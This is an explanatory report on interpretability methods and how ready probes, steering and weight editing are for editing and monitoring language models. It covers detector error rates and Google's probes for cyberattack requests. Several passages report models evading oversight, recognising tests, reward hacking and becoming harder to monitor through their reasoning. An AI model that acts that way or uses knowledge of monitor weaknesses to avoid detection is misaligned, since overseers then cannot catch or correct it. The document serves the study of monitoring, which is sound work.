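# How ready interpretability methods are for editing and monitoring language models

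## What do interpretability methods read and change inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers design the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers inside the model, and looking at those numbers one by one reveals almost nothing about what the model will do. Interpretability research tries to explain, predict or change a model's behaviour using those numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's value for safety, contrasts interpretability with testing that looks only at outputs.

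Between 2016 and 2019, researchers trained many small classifiers on the internal activations of neural networks that process language, to test whether they could recover properties such as word class or sentence length. Around 2020, a group working on image models began to describe networks as circuits of simple parts, and by mid-2024 researchers were extracting labelled components from models with billions of parameters. Developers now also want to use such methods to correct models or monitor them during use.

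### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a table. In the models researchers commonly study, each vector has several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, of which LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32.

Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, so the vector for "it" can pick up information from the noun that the word refers to. The feed-forward block works on each token separately. Researchers often treat it as a memory in which one matrix detects a pattern in the vector and a second matrix outputs what training has associated with that pattern.

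Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Leaving aside a normalisation step, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of practical methods, write the update at layer l in two lines:

x_mid = x_l + attention(x_l)

x_(l+1) = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can work out what each block contributed to it. They can also add their own vector, which later layers process like any other contribution. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts these scores into probabilities and draws its next token from them.

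The weights are the numbers in the model's matrices, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the vectors the weights produce at each layer for each token, and they are specific to a single run. Methods that use either one need white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. A customer who uses a model through a company's interface has only black-box access, which covers inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model writes out.

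### Concepts as directions

Most of the methods assume that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that the further an activation lies along a direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The idea goes back to word vectors, where subtracting "queen" from "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the assumption into two parts: adding the vectors of two concepts represents their combination, and the length of a concept's vector represents its intensity.

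These directions seldom line up with single neurons, since one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A space with a thousand dimensions has only a thousand exactly perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones, so a model can store many more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts interfere little with each other as long as few are active at once.

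The assumption that concepts are directions has to be tested case by case. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version is false because the days of the week lie on a circle in two open models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute because any counterexample can count as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to be limited to one model, one place in the network, one concept and one set of test data.

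An experiment with a network trained on records of the board game Othello illustrates why. Classifiers that looked for a direction separating black stones from white were only 62 to 75% accurate, while classifiers that looked for one separating "my stones" from "your stones" in the same network reached 99%. The network held the information in terms the researchers had not first thought of. Other relations may have no such direction. In two language models, researchers found a direction linking countries to their capitals but none linking companies to their chief executives, apparently because companies and their chief executives appear together less often in the training text. A team that wants a direction for deception or weapons knowledge has to establish that its own model has one.

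### The main methods

A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher runs texts with and without the property through the model, records the activation at a chosen layer (often at the last token) and fits the classifier to those records. The simplest probe is a single direction w. Its score for an activation x is the dot product w·x, and a score above some threshold counts as a detection. Probing does not change the model. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes can only find properties somebody has already defined, because the method needs labelled examples.

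A steering vector is a direction that a developer adds to or subtracts from a model's activations while the model runs. Developers most often compute it by taking the average activation over prompts that elicit a behaviour and subtracting the average over prompts that elicit the opposite behaviour. They then multiply the vector by a strength, usually chosen by trial and error, and add it at one or more layers. The vector has no effect if the strength is too low, and it disrupts text unrelated to the behaviour if the strength is too high.

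Weight editing changes the model's stored weights, so the effect lasts. Ordinary fine-tuning may adjust every weight, whereas an edit is meant to change one fact or behaviour and leave the rest alone. In the general form that Zhang and colleagues give, the editor first marks the weights that may change, then searches for the update that minimises the sum of two penalties, one for how far the model still is from the desired new behaviour and one for how far it has drifted from its old behaviour on a sample of other inputs. The calculation does not directly protect behaviour that the sample leaves out.

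A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that approximates an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary typically holds 16 to 128 times as many directions as the activation has dimensions. An encoder turns the activation x into a list of strengths, a, most of which are zero, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation x̂. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many directions, and λ sets the balance. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers usually label it by looking at the texts that activate it most. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its strength made the model write about the bridge. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labelled concepts in advance.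 However, its reconstructions are imperfect, and its dictionary may lack the concept someone is looking for.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another to test its effect. A well-known version from 2022 starts with a model that correctly places the Space Needle in Seattle. The researcher adds noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle", then restores the original activation at a single layer and token and measures how much of the probability returns. A large recovery marks a place that carries the needed information. The method detects only what differs between the two runs. For example, swapping activations between prompts about the capitals of France and Italy can show where the model distinguishes Paris from Rome, but not where it determines that the answer should be a city, because both prompts ask for one.

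A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers believe carry out some computation together. To find one, they treat the model as a graph, test the connections by patching, prune those that make little difference to the task, and then try to explain what each remaining part does. For example, one proposed circuit in GPT-2 Medium completes the sentence "The official language of France is". A good circuit should reproduce the full model's behaviour on the task and include all the important parts without any unnecessary ones. The circuits published so far have often fallen short of this standard.

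Another method uses activation verbalizers, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in plain words. Unlike probes, which output numbers, they output sentences, but these also need to be checked.

### One vector, two claims

A toy case with three dimensions makes the difference between reading and steering concrete. Suppose a researcher has found the direction w = (0.8, 0, 0.6) for flattery, and the model's current activation is x = (1, 2, 0). The probe score is

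w·x = 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8.

Now the researcher steers the model toward flattery with strength 2. The new activation is x + 2w = (2.6, 2, 1.2), and its score is 0.8 × 2.6 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 2.8.

The score has gone up by exactly 2. The same would happen with any w of length 1, even one picked at random, because adding a positive multiple of a direction always raises the reading along it, so the rise is no evidence that the model will flatter anyone. Using w as a probe assumes that high scores go with flattering text, which can be tested on labelled text. If w is used as a steering vector, the assumption is that later layers will respond to the addition by producing flattery, and the only way to test this is to check the output. *RAPTOR* (2026), a paper on a new kind of probe, reports near-perfect success at pushing its probes' readings above 0.9999 or below 0.0001. This result measures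 control over the probes' readings, and the effect on the model's behaviour has to be measured separately.

The best vector for one job is usually not the best for the other. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, using the concepts of truthfulness and sentiment. They built a range of directions from the formula

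w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, Σ describes how widely activations scatter within each group, and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ the formula corrects strongly for scatter. With a very large λ it reduces to the plain difference of averages. They compared steering effects at a strength where each direction disturbed neutral text equally, so that no direction could win just by pushing harder. Steering favoured directions closer to the plain difference than probing did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

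The toy case suggests why a good detector may not make a good steering vector. Suppose flattery raises both the first and the third number in the activation, but the first also varies widely with the length of the text, so a good detector gives it little weight. A steering vector that did the same would leave out part of what flattery normally does to the activation. This result covers directions computed from this formula and may not hold in detail for probes trained in other ways. Even so, a team that has validated a probe still needs to validate the same vector for steering.

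### Decoding, influence and mechanism

Researchers use these methods to support three kinds of claim, each stronger than the last. The weakest is that a property can be decoded, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the activations. A stronger claim is that the activation influences the model's behaviour, so that changing it changes the behaviour in the expected way. The strongest is that researchers understand the mechanism, the steps by which the model gets from input to output.

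Decoding information from a model's activations does not show that the information affects the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a probe that separates true statements from false ones into SAE features, then removed different groups of those features to see how the model's behaviour changed. The features most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones the model was using, and those could not be identified from the probe's direction alone. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. Patching some middle-layer activations flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes easily read the count from activations that no longer affected the answer.

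A method can change a model's behavior without revealing the mechanism behind it. A steering vector may reliably make a model more cautious while nobody knows which later components respond to it or what else they do. Full accounts of a mechanism exist mainly for small systems. One small transformer learned to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and researchers eventually worked out that it used a Fourier transform, which no person would use for the task. Sharkey and colleagues count an explanation as understanding if it allows successful predictions, even on arbitrary inputs, or has practical use.

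Decoding can be enough for monitoring. A monitor can use an activation pattern that only correlates with a problem, provided the correlation holds in data the monitor has not seen before. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of deception. Features that recognise deception may be hard to separate from mechanisms that cause it, but a monitor that flags both will catch the dangerous mechanisms. It will also raise false alarms, perhaps when a user asks for a summary of a novel about a con man.

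An edit must at least change activations or weights that influence the model's behaviour. A narrow and lasting edit also requires knowing what else the edited components do. The weights that store one fact may also be used for others, and an editor who does not know this cannot predict what will break. Sharkey and colleagues therefore expect precise editing to require strong descriptions of mechanisms. Testing the edited model can replace some of that knowledge, but only for the kinds of input tested.

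### Four uses

The methods have four uses, which differ in what they change and whom a mistake affects. A developer makes a lasting edit to the weights once, before releasing the model. The edit adds nothing to the cost of running the model, and it reaches every user, along with any side effects. Steering acts while the model runs and leaves the weights alone, so a developer can apply it to only some requests, vary its strength, or switch it off when it causes trouble.

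Runtime monitoring uses a probe or another detector to check a deployed model's inputs, activations or outputs without changing the model's computation. If the detector gives a high score, the system may stop the answer, send the conversation to a slower and more careful check, or alert a person. The detector runs on ordinary traffic, nearly all of it harmless, so its readiness depends on error rates and running cost as much as on what it can decode.

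Before release, a small number of specialists investigate the model offline on a limited set of test cases. They can therefore use methods too slow for live traffic, such as patching, which needs a fresh run of the model for every component tested. They can also work with weaker evidence, because they can use a suspicious feature to form a hypothesis about how the model might misbehave and then test the model directly. If the hypothesis is wrong, they lose some hours of work.

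## What would make a method ready for editing or monitoring?

Researchers publish hundreds of interpretability papers every year, but most of this work has not produced anything that people use outside the field, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026). Its companion position paper, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), draws on a 2024 analysis by Mosbach and colleagues. That analysis found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mainly for their concepts, and that most citations do not credit the paper with changing how people train, design or evaluate models.

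Orgad and colleagues blame this partly on incentives. Conferences accept papers that only introduce a new method, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Many experiments also use small models and measure only the next token, whereas real use involves whole answers. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

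Some researchers object that nobody can predict which techniques will prove useful, so curiosity should guide the field. Orgad and colleagues accept this for exploratory work, but a developer deciding whether to put a probe into a product needs evidence about that specific use.

### Five tests

A method is ready for a given use if it has a stated error rate, an advantage over the baseline (the simplest alternative that could do the same job), good performance under distribution shift, measured side effects and an affordable running cost. The checklist in Orgad and colleagues includes versions of the requirements on baselines, distribution shift and side effects. The error rate and the cost matter because a deployed method runs on far more inputs than anyone can inspect. Orgad and colleagues also ask for mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that changing the components named in an explanation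 has the predicted effects. That is a fair requirement for an explanation, but a monitor can work without providing an explanation.

A developer needs to know the error rate to decide what other protection a system requires. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, makes this point about AI models that monitor other AI models. It argues that performance measurements could inform how much monitoring a powerful agent needs and what kind.

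The false-alarm rate also needs a unit, such as per token or per answer. Suppose a probe scores every token and wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000, and the system raises an alarm whenever the probe flags any token. If errors on different tokens were independent, a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens would cause an alarm with probability 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%, which would make the product unusable despite the low rate per token.

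Comparing a method with a baseline such as prompting shows whether access to the model's internals is worth the extra effort. Most interpretability methods need white-box access and staff who know how to use it, while prompting needs neither. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often outperformed interpretability methods at steering models.

A monitor can be worth adding to a baseline that is better overall. Suppose a monitor that reads the text catches 90 of 100 harmful requests and a probe catches 70. If those 70 include 8 of the 10 that the text monitor missed, the two together catch 98. If all 70 are among the 90, the probe adds only false alarms.

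Distribution shift matters because users send inputs that differ from the data developers used to build a method, such as longer documents, other languages or requests that an attacker has reworded to avoid detection. Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test examples does not measure how well the method handles these inputs, since both parts share the same quirks. It is better to keep a whole kind of input, such as one language or one style of attack, out of training and use it for testing.

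Tests can also differ from real use in ways their designers do not expect. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that strongly tended to consider what an evaluator might want. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, although one might expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test.

The side effects of an edit or a steering vector are unintended changes in behaviour, which developers can look for by running standard benchmarks before and after the intervention. A monitor has side effects when the system around it refuses harmless requests. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the company chose a wider safety margin because of the model's increased cyber capabilities, and that its classifiers would therefore continue to block some benign or borderline uses.

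Running a method takes computation and staff time, and can add delay. A linear probe on LLaMA-3.1-8B adds about 4,000 multiplications per token to the roughly 8 billion the model already performs. Having a second language model of the same size read the same text would add about 8 billion. Most of the effort in using a probe goes into collecting labelled data and maintaining the probe.

### What an edit has to achieve

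Suppose a fictional company, Norvik, has moved its headquarters from Oslo to Bergen, and a developer wants to edit a model's weights to reflect the move.

Efficacy is the share of edits that work on the prompt used to make them, which here is "Norvik's headquarters are in the city of". A lenient measure counts the edit as a success if the model gives "Bergen" a higher probability than "Oslo", so a model that gives Bergen 4%, Oslo 3% and Trondheim 60% would pass. A stricter measure requires the model to answer "Bergen". An even stricter one checks whole paragraphs, because the model may begin with the right city and return to Oslo two sentences later.

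Generalisation to paraphrases is the share of reworded prompts, such as "Which city is Norvik run from?", that also produce the new answer. If an edit fails this test, the model has learned only a response to one string of words.

Specificity is the share of prompts the edit should not affect whose answers stay the same. The hardest of these prompts are about facts closely related to the edited one. If an edit changes where Norvik is based, the model should still place other Oslo companies in Oslo and give the same founding year for Norvik. Developers also need to check general abilities such as arithmetic and coding.

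It is harder to make the model consistent with what an edited fact implies. If an edit moves Norvik's headquarters from Oslo to Bergen, the model should also place the headquarters in Vestland, the county where Bergen lies, and stop directing visitors to Oslo's airport. To answer correctly, it must combine the new fact with others it already has. Published fact editors have tended to do worse on these implications than on paraphrases. Tests can only sample the implications, because nobody can list them all.

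Persistence means that an edit survives later events such as a long conversation, a user who insists on the old answer, further fine-tuning, and compression of the weights to save memory. It matters most when the edit is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model whose weights are public, since anyone can try to train the knowledge back in.

The last criterion is how many edits a model can undergo without too much damage. A developer who maintains a model's knowledge may need thousands of edits, and small amounts of damage add up. Testing each edit on a fresh copy of the model would not reveal this accumulated damage. If each edit had a 99.9% chance of leaving any given unrelated fact intact, and the damage from different edits were independent, about 90% of unrelated facts would survive 100 edits but only 37% would survive 1,000.

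A single score can hide a failure on one of these criteria. An editor that does nothing has perfect specificity, and a model that answers "Bergen" to every question has perfect efficacy. An editor with 100% efficacy, 90% on paraphrases and 20% specificity still averages 70%. Some researchers use the harmonic mean instead, which is more sensitive to low values and gives 42% here.

### Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning

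The simplest alternative to the Norvik edit is to add a sentence about the move to the instructions the model receives with every request. This takes a minute and is easy to undo. For a service that handles 10 million requests a day, a 20-token sentence would add 200 million input tokens a day. At the list price of $8 per million input tokens in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), that would cost $1,600 a day, and a thousand corrections of that length would cost $1.6 million a day.

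Retrieval avoids most of this overhead. The developer keeps the corrections in a database, and the system searches it for each request and adds only the relevant entries to the prompt. Staff can read, change and delete the entries. The method fails when the search misses the right entry, or when the model does not use the entries it is given.

Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the desired answers. Like an edit, it doesn't lengthen the prompt. The developer has to run the same checks for side effects, so a fair comparison uses the same facts and tests for both methods.

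The case for weight editing is stronger when a developer releases the weights and no longer controls the prompt or the database. It is also stronger when the aim is to remove knowledge, because an instruction not to mention something leaves that knowledge in the model. To change a single fact in a service the developer runs, an edit would have to work better than adding one sentence to the prompt or the database.

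### Why rare harm makes monitoring difficult

Researchers often summarise a detector's quality by its AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. AUROC does not depend on how common harmful cases are, even though this affects how useful an alarm is.

Consider a service with 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector that catches 90% of the harmful ones. It finds 90 and misses 10. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 100,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless requests. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is

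90 / (90 + 99,999) ≈ 0.09%.

The table extends the calculation to lower false positive rates. The last column assumes that a person spends two minutes reviewing each alarm.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 0.09% | about 3,300 |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% | about 340 |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 8% | about 36 |
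| 0.001% | about 100 | 47% | about 6 |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the company would need more than 400 full-time reviewers, and only about one in every 1,100 alarms they checked would be a real case. On a balanced test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the same detector would produce 900 correct alarms and 10 false ones, a precision of about 99%.

AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, including those that would flag a fifth of all traffic. Suppose detector A scores 90% of harmful requests above every harmless one and the other 10% at random, so its AUROC is 0.95. Detector B scores every harmful request above 99% of the harmless ones but below the remaining 1%, so its AUROC is 0.99. If the company can tolerate a false positive rate of only 0.1%, detector A catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests and detector B catches none.

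Other summary measures have a similar weakness. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, multiplies the share of bad cases caught by the share of good cases left alone. The detector in the table would score 0.891 with a false positive rate of 1% and 0.899 with a rate of 0.1%. The measure is suitable for comparing how easy different models are to monitor, but it barely changes when a detector raises 90,000 more false alarms a day. To decide whether to deploy a detector, a company needs to know the share of harmful cases it catches at a false positive rate the company can tolerate.

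Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to establish. A standard statistical rule estimates the highest plausible rate after a test with no false alarms by dividing 3 by the number of trials. If a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless requests, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 false alarms a day on 10 million harmless requests. To support a claim of 0.001%, a team would need to test about 300,000 harmless requests that resemble real traffic and get no false alarms.

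### Responding to alarms and replacing models

How many false alarms a company can accept depends on what each alarm triggers. 100,000 a day may be acceptable if an alarm only sends the request to a slower second detector, but even 100 a day may be too many if it closes a customer's account.

When Claude Fable 5.2's classifiers block a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). This is a middle course between refusing and answering as usual, since a user with a harmless question still gets an answer, though from a weaker model. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. The drop could mean fewer false alarms or more missed harm, and the count alone is not enough to tell which. Anthropic says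 the safeguards are as robust as before.

The response also has to come in time. A system can stop a written answer halfway, but it cannot recall an email an agent has sent, so a monitor meant to prevent such actions has to finish before each one. Waiting two seconds for the monitor at each of 200 steps adds almost seven minutes to an agent's task. A probe can give its score while the model runs. A monitor that reviews records overnight avoids the delay, but it can only detect harm after it happens.

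White-box methods are particularly burdensome to maintain because each new model has new weights. A direction that represented "flattery" in the old model may represent nothing in the new one, so the team has to rebuild and retest the probe. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so a team might have to do this every ten weeks. A monitor that reads text can keep running when the model changes, although the team still needs to recheck its error rates. Test data can also become outdated. OpenAI notes that a newer model may easily recognise that a test environment is artificial, even if it seemed realistic to an older model.

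### Why demand for white-box monitoring has grown

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (December 2026) as the degree to which people can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other available evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The primer also warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. The "other available evidence" could include activations, but developers have so far had an easier source in the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

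This written reasoning is the black-box baseline that a probe has to beat or supplement. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that had access to it did better than monitors that had only the model's actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. According to the paper, a developer can also replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, which is equally capable and easier to monitor but uses more computation.

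*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with contributors from several leading laboratories, called this source promising but possibly fragile. Six months later, *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warned that technical and commercial pressures could end the opportunity to monitor models this way. One such pressure comes from safety work. Developers may want to train a model's individual reasoning steps, which could improve its behaviour but make its reasoning a worse guide to what it is doing.

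In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged "the decrease in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability" in the system card for its new flagship model, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. TNW (2026) reported more specifically that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. The Stack linked the change to the model's ability to perform tasks without first putting them into words. Computation that happens entirely within the model's layers leaves no text for a monitor to read, but it still produces activations.

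OpenAI disputes the more alarming accounts. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", according to TNW. The system card describes the model's underlying alignment as the main protection against harm in this kind of deployment, and monitoring as an additional layer.

Evidence for the trend comes from more than one company's model. In May 2026 UK AISI used 25 expert interviews and a literature review to describe how existing oversight methods could degrade. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) then used the institute's pre-release tests to track the properties that make models monitorable. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

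These results make probes more attractive because the baseline is getting worse, but they don't lower the probes' own error rate. Probes may even become harder to build, since researchers who label examples by reading a model's reasoning will have less evidence to work from.

Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos 5.2 shows what developers hope to gain from white-box access. A model may recognise a test without saying so, which makes its good behaviour in the test less reassuring. Anthropic therefore had an investigator with interpretability tools review test transcripts, and a judge score how far internal signs of this recognition were connected to the model's choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the score reached the threshold for a concrete connection in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic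 gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Companies are now arranging for such work on a larger scale. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals inside OpenAI, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Two months earlier, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) announced probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on its task. Goodfire says this detection is efficient enough to run in real time at scale, but it is describing its own product.

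## Can probes catch misuse of a deployed model?

A user misuses a model by getting it to help with something harmful, such as breaking into a computer network or making a chemical weapon. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but some users get around the training, so companies also monitor traffic. They can have a second language model read every conversation, or they can use a probe, which takes far less compute.

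In January 2026, Google and Anthropic both published detailed accounts of using probes to catch misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how they built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They report that their findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

### Google's probes for cyberattacks

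Harmful requests about computer security are hard to identify because they resemble legitimate ones. A company's security engineer and an intruder may both ask how a known flaw works. The probes read activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes the user's input. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether probes could detect harm in the model's answers.

They trained on 3,175 examples, of which 1,928 were short attack requests, 1,206 were short harmless prompts and 41 were multi-turn attacks, meaning conversations whose harmful purpose emerges over several messages. For each prompt i, let X_i be the activations of all its tokens, and let the label ℓ_i be 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless prompt. The probe f turns X_i into one score. Training searches for the probe and the constant b that minimise

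Σ_i BCE(σ(f(X_i) + b), ℓ_i).

The function σ converts the score into a probability. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the probability moves away from the label. For an attack, the penalty is 0.11 if the probe outputs a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 if it outputs 0.01.

The training prompts were short, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. The activations of many prompts that long do not fit in the memory of the training chips. Training one probe on long prompts cost the team 22 times as much, so they looked for a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

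All the test sets differed from the training data in some way. For example, the harmless traffic for training and testing came from different Google products. The team made long harmless prompts by surrounding users' coding requests with public code until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Each long attack contained a short harmful request within a similar amount of code.

### Why averaging hides a short harmful passage

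The simplest design scores each token with a direction w and takes the mean over all n tokens:

f_mean = (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j.

Suppose such a probe gives harmful tokens a score of 5 and harmless tokens a score of −1, and flags any prompt whose mean score is above 0. A prompt of 100 tokens, half of them harmful, has a mean of 2. If the same 50 harmful tokens appear in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the mean is −0.9997, so the probe does not flag the prompt.

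An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others. A small neural network first converts each activation x_j into a shorter vector y_j. The probe then computes

f_attention = Σ_h [ Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j) (v_h·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j) ].

Each head h has a learned vector q_h that sets how much a token counts and another, v_h, that sets how harmful it looks. This weighting helps with prompts of moderate length, but enough harmless tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones. Suppose each harmful token in the example gets 148 times the weight of a harmless one. In the short prompt, the harmful tokens hold 99% of the weight, and the score is 4.96. In the long prompt, their combined weight is about 7,400 against 899,950 for the rest, and the score is −0.95.

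Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax design avoids this dilution by taking the single highest token score for each head:

f_MultiMax = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j).

Adding harmless tokens can never lower this score but can raise it, because among a million tokens a few may score high by accident. One MultiMax probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts.

The design they selected for further experiments is a compromise. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest result. For one head,

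r_t = Σ_{j=t−9..t} α_j (v·y_j) / Σ_{j=t−9..t} α_j, and f_rolling = max_t r_t,

where α_j is the attention weight of token j. A harmful passage competes only with its immediate neighbours, and one odd token has less influence than under MultiMax.

Kramár and colleagues also gave the problem to AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones. Starting from an attention probe, it tested about 2,500 designs and arrived at a variant of MultiMax by itself.

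### What the probes caught and missed

The table compares three probes trained on short prompts with an attention probe trained on both short and long prompts, and with two Gemini models instructed to classify each prompt. The selected probe uses the rolling-window design.

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short harmless security questions flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted test error |
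|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 11.41% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.07% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 6.71% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe with long training | 0.6% | 1.17% | 7.04% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.09% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.71% | 13.42% | 20.85% | 2.21% |

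Changing the probe's design solved most of the problem with long prompts. The selected probe missed 3.03% of long attacks, fewer than either Gemini model, although its training set contained no long prompts. It still missed more than a quarter of multi-turn attacks, about twice Flash's share, but it had only 41 multi-turn attacks to train on.

The weighted test error in the last column combines nine test sets, including some that the table leaves out. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. These weights reflect how rare attacks are and how little Google wants to disturb ordinary users. The published totals follow if one first averages each kind of error across its test sets. For Flash those averages are 0.5%, 11.51% and 16.88%, so the weighted error is

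(50 × 0.5 + 5 × 11.51 + 2 × 16.88) / 57 ≈ 2.04%.

A monitor with a weighted error of 2.04% can therefore still miss more than a tenth of attacks. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64% and missed about 17% of attacks on average.

The paper claims in its text that a variant of the selected probe outperforms all the language models, but its results table, which is the better guide, contradicts this. In the table, that variant has a weighted error of 2.50%, which is higher than the errors for Flash and Pro and lower only than the 3.71% for Flash Lite, the smallest model.

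The ranking depends on the error weights. An earlier version of the analysis gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5 and used stricter thresholds. The selected probe then scored 0.88%, ahead of Pro at 0.94% and Flash at 1.32%, but it missed 39% of multi-turn attacks. A company could reasonably prefer the probe if it cares mostly about false alarms, or Flash if it cares more about missed attacks.

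Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation data. They resampled these training runs many times to check their comparisons. The selected probe beat the mean linear probe every time and the ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of comparisons. It beat AlphaEvolve's best design only 51% of the time, so the results do not identify a single best design. The ordinary attention probe was among the best on academic classification tasks where training and test data came from the same source, but it is weaker when prompts in use are much longer than those in training.

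### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade is a sequence of detectors in which one that uses little compute handles the easy cases and passes the rest to one that uses more. Google's version sets two thresholds for the probe's score. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one. If the score is between the two, a language model reads the prompt and decides.

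To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every prompt to the language model. They then reassign prompts to the probe, working inward from its lowest and highest scores. At each step, they make the change that adds the least error per language model call avoided. Some changes reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

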